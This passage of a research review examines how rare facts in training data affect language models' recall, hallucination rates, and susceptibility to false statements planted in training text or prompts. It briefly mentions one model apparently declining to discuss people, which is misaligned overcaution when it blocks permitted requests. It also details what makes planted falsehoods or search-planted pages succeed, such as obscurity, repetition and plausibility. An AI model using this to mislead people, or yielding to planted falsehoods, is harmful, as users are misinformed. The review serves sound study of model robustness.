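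Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, tested even fewer exposures. They mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into educational web pages and varied the number of exposures from 1 to 256. Their models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 exposures. The models had only around 40 million parameters, so the same numbers may not hold for a commercial model.

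Lu and Zhang's main finding is that the number of exposures a model needs to learn a fact depends on how its developer trains it. Some developers save money by doing most of the arithmetic with 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Models trained this way were only about 2% worse at predicting ordinary web text, but they needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to learn the same facts. The usual measure of training quality averages over all tokens, so it gives little weight to rare facts. Two models with the same training text and almost the same overall score can therefore differ in how many rare facts they know, and a density map cannot use the same cut-off for both.

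Repetition works much better when the wording varies. In *Physics of Language Models*, an earlier part of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of these people, and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, the models memorised the text but mostly could not answer questions about it. A companion paper, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), reports their accuracy as 9.7%. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy was 96.6%.

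Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' internal activity and traced the difference to where the models stored the information. A model that had read varied biographies linked a birth city to the person's name, whereas a model that had read only one version linked the city to all the words before it. The second model could therefore complete the original sentence but could not answer a direct question.

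When only a group of "celebrities" had several varied biographies, the models also became better at answering questions about everyone else. An obscure fact may therefore be easier to retrieve if the training text covers similar facts about famous entities well.

A density map should therefore count 50 copies of one page as much less than 50 independent pages, even if the developer left all the copies in. Varied wording does not seem to reduce how much a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about as many bits per parameter from reworded biographies as from identical ones, and sometimes slightly more.

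### Stored facts that a model cannot reach

The memorised biographies show that a model can contain a fact and still fail to answer a question about it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for the same problem in commercial models. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first show at the Boardwalk club.

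To test whether a model had encoded a fact, the researchers gave it the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer. The model had to complete the sentence or answer a question placed at the end of the passage. They collected eight responses to each task and counted the fact as encoded if most responses to either task were correct. They chose facts that a reader could not easily guess from the passage.

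The researchers tested whether a model could recall the fact by asking it four questions without the passage. Two were about which club Oasis first played at, and two were about which band played its first show at that club. A model passed only if most of its responses to each question were correct. The researchers ran the questions with thinking, where the model writes intermediate text before it answers, and without it.

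GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without thinking, and 11% or 12% with thinking.

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least popular fifth of pages, measured by page views, with facts from the most popular fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from unpopular pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 63.3% from unpopular pages and 84.6% from popular ones. In this model, lower popularity affected recall of stored facts more than it affected whether they were stored.

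Part of the overall gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds once, but recall requires four successes, including two on questions that reverse the order in which Wikipedia gives the fact. Models generally did worse on reversed questions, although they picked the right answer from a list about as well in either direction. But the definitions cannot explain the difference between popular and unpopular pages, because the researchers applied the same tests to both.

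These results change how to read the older work on rare facts. From BLOOM's results, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Nobody has built a model near that size, yet the strongest models now store nearly all the facts that Calderon and colleagues took from little-read Wikipedia pages. Smaller models still have large gaps. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%.

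The finding also does not extend to everything a commercial model might have read. Developers tend to favour Wikipedia in their training data, and even a little-read article may have copies and paraphrases elsewhere. The founding dates of small towns or the rulings of lower courts may appear in far less text. The models may never have stored the facts needed for Li's hardest questions, which even Gemini 3.1 Pro could not answer, but a test without the original passage cannot rule out that they stored the facts and failed to recall them.

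Missing facts and facts that are hard to recall leave a model open to manipulation in different ways. If a model never stored Lattice's founding year, a planted year only fills a gap, and more thinking is unlikely to produce the right one. If the model stored the true year but has trouble recalling it, it might give the planted year when asked directly and still produce the true one when it has the right context or more time to think.

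Thinking helps much more with facts a model has encoded. With thinking, models designed for it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those they had not encoded. Thinking also helped Gemini 3 Pro more on unpopular pages than on popular ones, narrowing the gap in recall between them from about 21 points to 12.5.

Facts are also easier to strengthen when a model already has some latent knowledge of them. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model to match 800 medical terms with their identifiers. It needed an average of 2.9 passes through the training set to learn the matches it already had some latent knowledge of, and 11.4 passes to learn the rest. A developer may therefore be able to restore a true fact quickly if the model still has some latent knowledge of it.

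The same dependence on earlier exposure may protect some obscure facts from replacement. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers continued pretraining several models on updated information. How often an entity had appeared in the original training text was the strongest predictor of whether a model learned or retained the update. Models learned updates about common entities briefly and then lost them, while updates about rare entities produced small, short-lived gains or none at all. A model may therefore have only weak knowledge of the truth about an obscure company but also have trouble learning a falsehood about it. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the weak knowledge seems to have mattered more, since the same number of false articles did more damage on obscure topics.

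## Why rare facts produce fabricated answers

Researchers usually call a fabricated answer a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of lead author Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

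Part of the explanation is statistical. The number of facts that appear exactly once in a training corpus gives an estimate of how much the corpus leaves out. Under certain assumptions, that estimate sets a minimum for how often a model will fabricate.

### Estimating what the training text leaves out

Suppose a corpus contains N statements of people's birthdays, sampled at random from all the birthday statements that people write. Alan Turing found a way to estimate the probability that the next such statement is about someone the corpus never mentions, even though nobody can count the missing people directly. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

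If we remove a random statement from a corpus of N statements and treat it as the next to arrive, it concerns someone new only if no other statement in the corpus is about that person. The chance of this is the singleton rate, which is the number of people with exactly one statement divided by N. Future statements come from the same source as the removed one, so the singleton rate is also a good estimate of the chance that a future statement concerns someone new.

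For example, imagine a corpus with 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Twenty million people have one statement each, perhaps in an obituary, and the other 80 million statements are about 5 million better-known people. The singleton rate is the share of statements about people who appear only once. It is 20% here, even though those people make up 80% of the people in the corpus. At that rate, about one in five further statements would be about someone missing from the corpus.

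A larger corpus does not necessarily lower the rate. Kalai and Vempala (2024) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that under Zipf's law and similar patterns, a constant share of items often appears exactly once, however large the sample.

### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala connect this estimate to fabrication through calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a calibrated language model produces each kind of statement about as often as people write it. If 20% of new birthday statements concern unfamiliar people, the model should assign about 20% of its probability to such statements. But nearly all the possible ones are false, and the model has no information for picking out the true ones, so about 20% of the birthday statements it produces when writing freely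 will be fabrications.

Their result has the form

fabrication rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − corrections

The proof applies to arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as what a certain woman ate for lunch last Tuesday, where and why. If half of all such facts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model will fabricate about half of the lunches it describes. The proof doesn't apply to sums, because a model can learn the rule behind them. It also assumes that every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true.

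For the bound to hold with 99% confidence, one of its corrections must be 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. This correction is tiny for statements about lunches, because the number of possible false statements is enormous. But a birthday has only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the correction is about 82 percentage points, which makes the bound useless.

### The singleton-rate theorem, with birthdays

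Kalai and colleagues later proved a version that works for birthdays and also covers questions and "I don't know" answers. Each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and there is only one way to write it. The training text contains only right answers and "I don't know". Users ask each question as often as it appears in training. Then, with at least 99% probability,

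error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here W is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. In the example, W is 364 and N is 100 million, so the two middle terms come to about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would give a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time. The theorem also shows that some calibrated method can keep the error rate to about 20.1%, so the 18% minimum is close to the lowest achievable rate.

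The third term grows quickly as the number of examples falls. With 10,000 birthday statements it is about 90 percentage points, so the theorem guarantees nothing. An auditor therefore can't apply the formula to a set as small as the founding dates of towns in Maine, although models presumably tend to fabricate those dates too.

The proof relates writing statements to sorting them into true and false. The sorting task mixes true birthday statements with an equal number of false ones, and the model accepts a statement if it gives that date a probability above 1 in 364. Suppose the model has learned every birthday in the corpus. For a person who isn't in the corpus, it can only give each date a probability of 1 in 365, so it rejects every date, including the right one. Such people account for 20% of the true statements, which are half of the mix, so the model missorts 10% of the mix. Kalai and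 colleagues prove that a model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting, apart from the corrections, so the lower bound on its error rate when writing is again about 20%.

Miscalibration, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers it accepts and the frequency of those answers in real text. Both are 80% here, so δ is zero. Pretraining tends to keep δ near zero, because if the two values differed, scaling the probabilities of the accepted answers up or down would improve the model's predictions.

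Suppose the model answers "I don't know" about everyone it has never read about. It then makes no errors. The answers it accepts now include "I don't know", which raises their total probability to 100%, but they still account for 80% of the training text. This makes δ 20 points, and the minimum error rate falls to zero. The theorem therefore shows that a model can avoid fabricating, but only by departing from the text that pretraining teaches it to imitate.

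The theorem distinguishes facts that appear once from facts that appear more often. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to fabricate answers about the more frequent facts, though they allow that limited capacity could cause it to. Real models need more repetition than this ideal learner. Lu and Zhang's small models, for instance, rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. An auditor should therefore treat the singleton rate as a minimum and expect fabrications about many facts that appear in several documents.

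### Testing the link

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction on very simple models that learn only which item tends to follow which. They trained the models on lists of film facts, each with an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and varied how often the facts repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This is below the singleton rate, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

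They then fine-tuned four older language models, versions of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. These models also fabricated less when fewer of the biographies were singletons. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut fabrication by about 40%. The model had become overconfident about some biographies and, when it wrote freely, produced them more often in place of doubtful ones. It had not learned more facts, and its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, so the repetition would do little for someone asking about an obscure person. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased fabrication, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%.

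Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found a bound that does not need calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. If K is the largest number of statements that could be true and U is the number of possible statements absent from the data, then with probability at least 1 − ε,

fabrication rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(εU))

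Suppose there is at most one true statement for every 10,000 unseen ones, and ε is 1%. The term in brackets is then 0.99, so a model that produces new statements 30% of the time fabricates at least 29.7% of the time. Corpus size does not appear in the formula, so collecting more text can't remove the problem if the model keeps producing new statements at the same rate.

This bound assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is doubtful for a capable model. A model that has read when someone died and at what age can narrow down the year of birth even if no document gives it. Das and Srivastava's main experiment doesn't resolve this doubt. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that innovation and hallucination rates rose together, but they counted a text as a hallucination if a judge decided that it was not a review, so the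 experiment didn't measure factual errors.

### Declining to answer

Whether a model fabricates an answer when it lacks a fact also depends on post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers shape how the model responds. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage guessing because they award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while declining to answer earns zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining.

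"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A random birthday guess then scores about −9 on average, and answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that also penalises wrong answers but not refusals. In April 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, with 57% of answers right, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so the most accurate model may not be the one that fabricates least. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most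 models' scores, so newer results are not comparable with these.

Some developers report wrong answers and abstentions separately in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online version of part of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, includes a test on facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when researchers collected them. Across 12 languages, the model answered wrongly 12.1% of the time and answered that it was unsure 55.2% of the time. It did not know or could not recall most of these facts, but it fabricated an answer in fewer than one in five of those cases.

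This balance can shift between versions of a model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it had no sources to consult. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. A hallucination rate alone doesn't show such shifts. The Next Web (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%, which could be due to more knowledge or more refusals.

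Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models to list every fact they knew about a subject, or to return an empty list if they knew nothing. The subjects included 100 invented ones, such as the National Archive of Future Events. GPT-5.4 made statements about 22 of these, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. None of the invented subjects had any supporting text, so the number of documents about a subject cannot explain the difference between models. Much of it probably comes from how the models were trained on when to decline.

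How often a model declines to answer also varies with its reasoning setting and the type of subject. Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty list for 90 of 500 real subjects on a low reasoning setting and for 15 on a high one. GPT-5.4 did so for 32 of 100 people, but for no more than 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training has made GPT-5.4 reluctant to discuss people. An auditor who treated every refusal as a sign of scarce training text would therefore misjudge both models.

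### Fabrications about famous subjects

Frequency is also an incomplete guide because models can fabricate answers from associations that are common in their training data. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", where he built his career. This association helps a model answer some questions about him, but it can also lead the model to state that he was born in Chicago rather than Honolulu.

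Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated wrong answers connected to the subject from fabrications with little connection to it. They gave LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, 12,293 unfinished sentences to complete with a fact. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. They classed the error as associated if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

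For the least popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, 5% of answers were right, 1% were associated fabrications and 94% were unassociated fabrications. For the most popular subjects, 52% were right, 14% were associated fabrications and 34% were unassociated fabrications. Popularity predicts errors well, since the error rate fell from 95% to 48% as popularity increased. But the share of errors that were associated fabrications rose from about 1% to 29%.

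Associated fabrications are hard to detect. Cheang and colleagues trained detectors on the model's internal activity and scored them by how often they ranked a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, where 50% is chance. The best detector scored 93% on unassociated fabrications but only 69% on associated ones. Using page views alone gave 87% and 48%. Some of the internal resemblance between associated errors and right answers follows from how the researchers defined the categories, but they also found the resemblance when they altered other parts of the model's processing.

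Training the model to decline had the same weakness. After training on unassociated fabrications, it declined 82% of new questions of that type, but also 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated fabrications, it declined only 33% of new questions of that type. Such training may therefore reduce fabrication mainly on obscure subjects and fail to correct errors about famous ones.

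Models can also choose a wrong answer because it is famous. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, gave models multiple-choice questions and changed only the fame of the wrong options. They report that models chose popular wrong answers 66% of the time in the harshest setting, where every wrong option was more famous than the right one. But almost any mistake in that setting would look like a preference for fame. A fairer test is to compare accuracy on the same questions when the wrong options are more or less famous.

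| Model | Random wrong options | All more famous than the right answer | All less famous than the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |

The two larger commercial models were about nine percentage points less accurate when the wrong options were famous than when they were obscure, while the two small models' accuracy barely changed. The bias toward famous options seems real but modest. In another setting, the right choice was "none of the above", and the wrong options were one famous name and two obscure ones. Models picked the famous name 34% of the time, each obscure name about 27% on average, and the right choice only 11%. Their tendency to avoid "none of the above" was much stronger than their preference for the famous name.

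The effect of popularity also differs between models when the prompt leaves open which facts to give. Giordano and Razniewski grouped subjects by popularity, measured as the number of Wikidata statements about each, and checked the models' output against Wikipedia and other web pages. These sources supported 51% of DeepSeek V3.2's statements about the least popular subjects and 63% about the most popular. For GPT-5.4, the share hardly changed, from 76% to 79%, but the model's coverage of the known facts rose from 24% to 39%. Llama 4 Scout's results changed little on either measure.

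GPT-5.4 may still know obscure subjects less well than famous ones, despite these results. The prompt invited shorter lists for less popular subjects, so a model could keep its accuracy up by leaving out what it was unsure of. Even the least popular subjects had a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters, so most of the long tail was excluded.

### What a planted answer would have to displace

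If a model gives every possible birthday a probability of 1 in 365, a planted date is as likely as the true one. ΔLL, the measure of preference that Churina and colleagues use, is zero, and any lasting shift towards the planted date makes it the most likely answer. For Einstein's birthday, the model might give the true date a probability of 0.95 and the planted one 0.0001. ΔLL is then about 9.2, and false text would have to close that whole gap before the planted date became more likely.

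Cheang and colleagues' results support part of this explanation. LLaMA-3-8B spread its probability over more answers when it produced unassociated fabrications than when it produced right answers or associated fabrications. Since 94% of its answers about the least popular subjects were unassociated fabrications, it probably gave no single answer a high probability for most of those questions, though it may have stored some of the facts and failed to recall them.

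None of the experiments in this section planted an answer, so it is an inference that models would adopt one more easily in these cases, and they might not always do so. In the continued-pretraining experiment described earlier, models barely learned updates about rare entities, so they might not learn a planted fact either. And if a developer has trained a model to decline, the planted answer has to displace "I don't know", which the model could also strongly prefer.

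Models may also be easy to manipulate on famous subjects when a falsehood fits what they already associate with the subject. A false claim that Obama was born in Chicago would start with a higher probability than one naming a random city, and Slocum and colleagues found that a falsehood's starting probability predicts how well it can be implanted. The number of documents that give his true birthplace might therefore matter less than how strongly the model associates him with Chicago.

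The statistical argument mainly concerns gaps in a model's knowledge, and filling a gap does not change an existing belief. The singleton rate does not show whether a fact learned from 50 documents is easier to overwrite than one learned from 50,000.

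## False statements placed in the prompt

A false statement in the prompt competes with the model's stored answer but does not replace it. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) create this conflict with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The model has relied on its training if it answers "Warsaw" and on the prompt if it answers "London". If scarce training text leaves only a weak preference for the true answer, models should give the false answer more often for obscure facts than for famous ones. Such tests provide little evidence about lasting change, but they require no training, so researchers can run them on commercial models as well as open ones.

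### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two scores for this competition. The persuasion score measures how far one piece of text, called a context, moves a model's answers to a question:

ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) × log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

Here q is a question about an entity, c is the context, and the sum runs over all possible answers a. The term p(a | c, q) is the probability of answer a when the context comes before the question, and p(a | q) is the average of that probability over all the contexts in the test. A context scores zero if it gives every answer its average probability.

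The susceptibility score describes the question. It is the average persuasion score of the contexts, weighted by how likely each one is:

χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) × ψ(c, q)

Suppose Lattice could have only two founding years, 1983 (the true one) and 1985, and the test has two equally likely contexts, one for each year. The model gives 1983 a probability of 0.9 after the true context and 0.1 after the false one, so the average is 0.5. With natural logarithms, the persuasion score of the false context is

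0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) = −0.161 + 0.529 = 0.368

The true context has the same score, because the numbers are symmetrical, so the susceptibility is also 0.368. The maximum in this example is ln 2 (about 0.693), which a model would reach if it always repeated the year in the prompt.

For Nvidia, the model might give the true year a probability of 0.98 after a true context and 0.90 after a false one. The average is 0.94, the two persuasion scores are 0.019 and 0.012, and the susceptibility is about 0.015, less than a twentieth of the figure for Lattice.

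Because the baseline is an average across contexts, the susceptibility would be zero if every context in the test gave 1985 and the model repeated it every time. The score measures how much the answer depends on which text is in the prompt, rather than how far it departs from the answer the model would give without any text. It also counts movement towards the truth the same as movement away from it.

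### A weak correlation with frequency

Du and colleagues calculated these scores for six Pythia models, a family of open models trained on The Pile. They used 122 relations, such as a country's official language, with 50 real and 50 invented entities for each. They also searched about a third of The Pile and counted how often each real entity appeared within 50 words of its answer.

For the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the Spearman correlation between this count and susceptibility was −0.23. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical), so more frequent pairs had only a weak tendency to be less susceptible. The pattern was clearer in the highest susceptibility scores, which fell as frequency rose. Scores for rare entities ranged from low to very high. The other model sizes showed a similar pattern.

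A correlation of −0.23 is too weak to predict much about a single fact. Its square is about 0.05, so frequency accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in the susceptibility ranking. If the two measures follow a joint normal distribution, the rarer of two randomly chosen facts will be the more susceptible one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An auditor who finds only five documents for a fact therefore can't tell from that count whether a false statement in the prompt would change the model's answer.

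The upper limit falls as the count rises, so a high count is more informative than a low one because it suggests that the answer is unlikely to be very pliable. The sample could explain part of this pattern, though. If it contains few very common pairs, there are fewer chances for one to have an extreme score.

The test also differs from an attack on a particular fact, because only six of the 600 contexts for each relation mentioned any given entity. The susceptibility score for France would therefore depend mostly on how much statements about other countries change the answer. Du and colleagues found that statements about the entity itself were usually much more persuasive.

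The comparison with invented entities was similarly mixed. On open questions, as opposed to yes-or-no ones, answers about real entities were significantly less susceptible than answers about invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations. The smallest model showed no significant difference for any relation, possibly because it had learned too little about the real entities.

### False answers at different stages of training

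Gottesman and colleagues prompted their one-billion-parameter model with text that directly contradicted a fact, such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", and counted a success if the model continued with "Rome". They had linked the entities in the training text, so they could count how often the subject had appeared with the true answer and with the false one. They compared pairs that had appeared together in 1 to 10 training steps with pairs that had done so in more than 100.

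The model adopted false answers most often when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together. This supports the sparsity hypothesis more directly than Du and colleagues' result. The model also adopted a false answer more often when that answer had rarely appeared with the subject. For example, France and Rome appear together in many documents, so the model would be less likely to adopt "Rome" as the capital of France than a city rarely mentioned with France.

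The effect of the false answer's frequency is surprising, because Slocum and colleagues found that more plausible falsehoods were easier to implant through training. One possible explanation is that documents mentioning both France and Rome teach the model how the two are related. Another is that a subject that often appears with the false answer tends to appear often in the training text overall. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

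The results also changed during training. The first saved copy of the model, after 10,000 steps, adopted 58% to 78% of the false answers, depending on how common the two pairs were. After about one full pass through the training text, the model was much more resistant where the associations were strong. Where they were weak, adoption fell after the first pass, partly recovered in the middle of training and fell again towards the end. Resistance at a given document count can therefore depend on when the developer stops training.

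Many of the early successes probably filled gaps in the model's knowledge. The researchers included any question that at least one saved copy had answered correctly, so a copy from early in training may not yet have learned the answer. The model can also succeed easily by copying, since the prompt's second sentence repeats the wording of the first.

Gottesman and colleagues also found that facts were easier to change in the final model if the model's answers had switched more often between right and wrong across six copies saved at different stages of training. This could help an auditor identify which rare facts are easy to change, but only if the developer has kept such copies.

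### Confidence and the size of the lie

A model's confidence in its own answer also predicts whether a false document will change it. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They altered the answer in a relevant document and placed the document in the prompt. The lower the probability a model had given its own answer, the more often it adopted the one in the document.

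Models also adopted an altered answer less often when it was further from the original. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation. The right answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It changed its answer to 45 mg when a document gave that figure, but still answered 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. With another document, it accepted "Sandra Gumulya" as the name of the tennis player Sandy Gumulya but rejected "Sandy Bubbleyumya".

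These models are old, and the researchers did not count training documents. But the result suggests one way rarity could matter, since a model tends to be less confident about facts it has rarely encountered. The size of the falsehood could also distort a comparison. Moving Lattice's founding year by two years and Nvidia's by fifty would make the model's belief about Lattice look easier to change, even if it knew both dates equally well.

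### Newer models and the wording of the prompt

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five newer models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. He divided the questions into three equal groups by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views. In the simplest test, a false sentence came just before the question. In another, the model answered first, and a user then presented the false sentence as a new source that disagreed. In a smaller test of 100 questions, he warned the model that the document might contain errors and told it to use its own knowledge.

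The table gives the share of questions on which each model adopted the false answer, first for the least viewed subjects and then for the most viewed.

| Model | False sentence alone | After the model's own answer | With an instruction to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% / 98.7% | 95.3% / 71.7% | 11.8% / 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% / 98.7% | 94.6% / 71.0% | 11.8% / 3.0% |
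| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% / 97.3% | 96.0% / 94.5% | 11.8% / 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% / 94.0% | 64.4% / 43.4% | 76.5% / 39.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% / 72.0% | 84.6% / 53.8% | 55.9% / 27.3% |

When the false sentence stood alone, popularity made almost no difference except in Llama 4. The other models adopted nearly every false answer, so their results could vary little with popularity. Popularity mattered much more when the conversation included the model's own answer, with gaps of 21 to 31 percentage points in every model except Gemini.

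The instruction to use stored knowledge had a larger effect than the subject's popularity in the three closed commercial models. With that instruction, Claude's rate of false answers on obscure subjects fell from 100% to about 12%. Each group had only 33 or 34 questions, so 12% is four false answers, and the remaining differences between obscure and famous subjects are uncertain for these models.

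Some of the effect of popularity may come from facts the models never knew. Without a false sentence in the prompt, they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, and Jeripity Venkata did not limit the comparison to the ones they got right. In a separate test, where the prompt reminded the model of its earlier answer, Llama adopted the falsehood on 83% of the questions it had got wrong and 57% of those it had got right. The other models showed much smaller differences, and only Llama's was statistically significant.

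Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models on the capitals of 218 countries. They estimated each country's frequency from how common its name is in general text. Seventeen models gave the capital they had stored, rather than the false one in the prompt, noticeably more often for countries with common names. Frequency had no such effect in Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, or in the smaller Qwen3-14B.

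Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations. Qwen3 models trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia, and may have learned even the rarest country's capital thoroughly. Alternatively, the frequency estimates may not match Qwen's private training data. The results also suggest a simpler explanation, that there was almost no variation for frequency to explain. With the standard wording, the 14-billion-parameter model never gave the stored capital, and the 32-billion-parameter model gave it about 2% of the time.

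When the researchers kept the false sentence in the prompt but replaced the question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the equivalent for another country, both models gave the stored capital about 95% of the time.

Models also adopted a falsehood more often when it was longer or repeated. All 31 models adopted it more often after a fluent passage of about 120 tokens than after a single false sentence, with a median increase of 19 percentage points. In the Pythia models, stating the false sentence twice raised adoption to between 85% and 97%.

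### The effect of instruction tuning

Instruction tuning fine-tunes a pretrained model to follow users' requests. Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, tested whether it also makes models more likely to accept users' mistakes. They gave models multiple-choice questions, each with a paragraph arguing for a wrong option. One paragraph argued that Virginia was the first US state because English colonists had founded Jamestown there in 1607.

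The researchers counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without the paragraph, so most of the changes replaced a right answer instead of filling a gap, though a few of the original answers could have been lucky guesses. The table shows how often four open models switched to the wrong option on questions from Natural Questions, a set based on real search queries, when the paragraph came in a separate user message.

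| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52.3% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.7% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.6% | 84.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6% | 84.3% |

Before tuning, all four models were most susceptible when the paragraph appeared as an earlier message from the assistant. After tuning, three were most susceptible when it came from the user. This fits the idea that tuning teaches models to give users' messages more weight. The comparison is imperfect because the untuned models had no standard chat format, so the researchers had to create one.

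Han and colleagues used questions that GPT-4 could easily answer, so most of the facts were probably well covered in training text. The high rates therefore suggest that a persuasive paragraph can mislead a model even about well-covered facts. A warning to disregard incorrect documents cut the average rate on the same questions by 69% for GPT-4o and 20% for GPT-4o mini, but had little effect on the four open models.

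Tuning does not always push models in this direction. Fouilhé and colleagues found that tuned Qwen3 models favored the stored answer over the prompt's about 13 percentage points less often than their untuned versions did, but the Instruct versions of Ministral 3 favored it about 21 points more often. They used plain text without a chat format, which keeps the comparison consistent but does not reflect how people normally use tuned models. Two models with the same training text could therefore respond very differently to the same false prompt, and a density map would not show the difference.

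### When a model should follow the prompt

Following the prompt is often the right response, because facts change. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of Argentina's men's football team, who were world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that match needs to accept the new result when a user or a search tool supplies it. The same behaviour can also lead it to accept a false report of the score.

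How much a model should resist a document's claims depends on whether the document is more reliable than the model's memory. Suppose a model's own answers are right 98% of the time for famous facts and 20% of the time for obscure ones, while the documents are right 80% of the time for both. Always following the documents would give 80% accuracy on both groups. The model would do better by keeping its own answers about famous facts and accepting the documents' answers about obscure ones.

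High susceptibility on rare facts can therefore be a sensible response to weak knowledge. It becomes a problem when someone chooses the documents to mislead, for example by planting false pages where a live search will find them. Documents about obscure facts might then be right less than 20% of the time, and following them would be worse than guessing from memory.

A useful test has to include true documents as well as false ones because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a model could get a perfect score on a test with only false documents by ignoring every document. In their paper *ClashEval*, Claude Opus and GPT-4o both adopted the document's answer about 90% of the time when it was right and their own was wrong. When the document was wrong and their own answer was right, Claude Opus adopted the false answer 31% of the time and GPT-4o 61% of the time.

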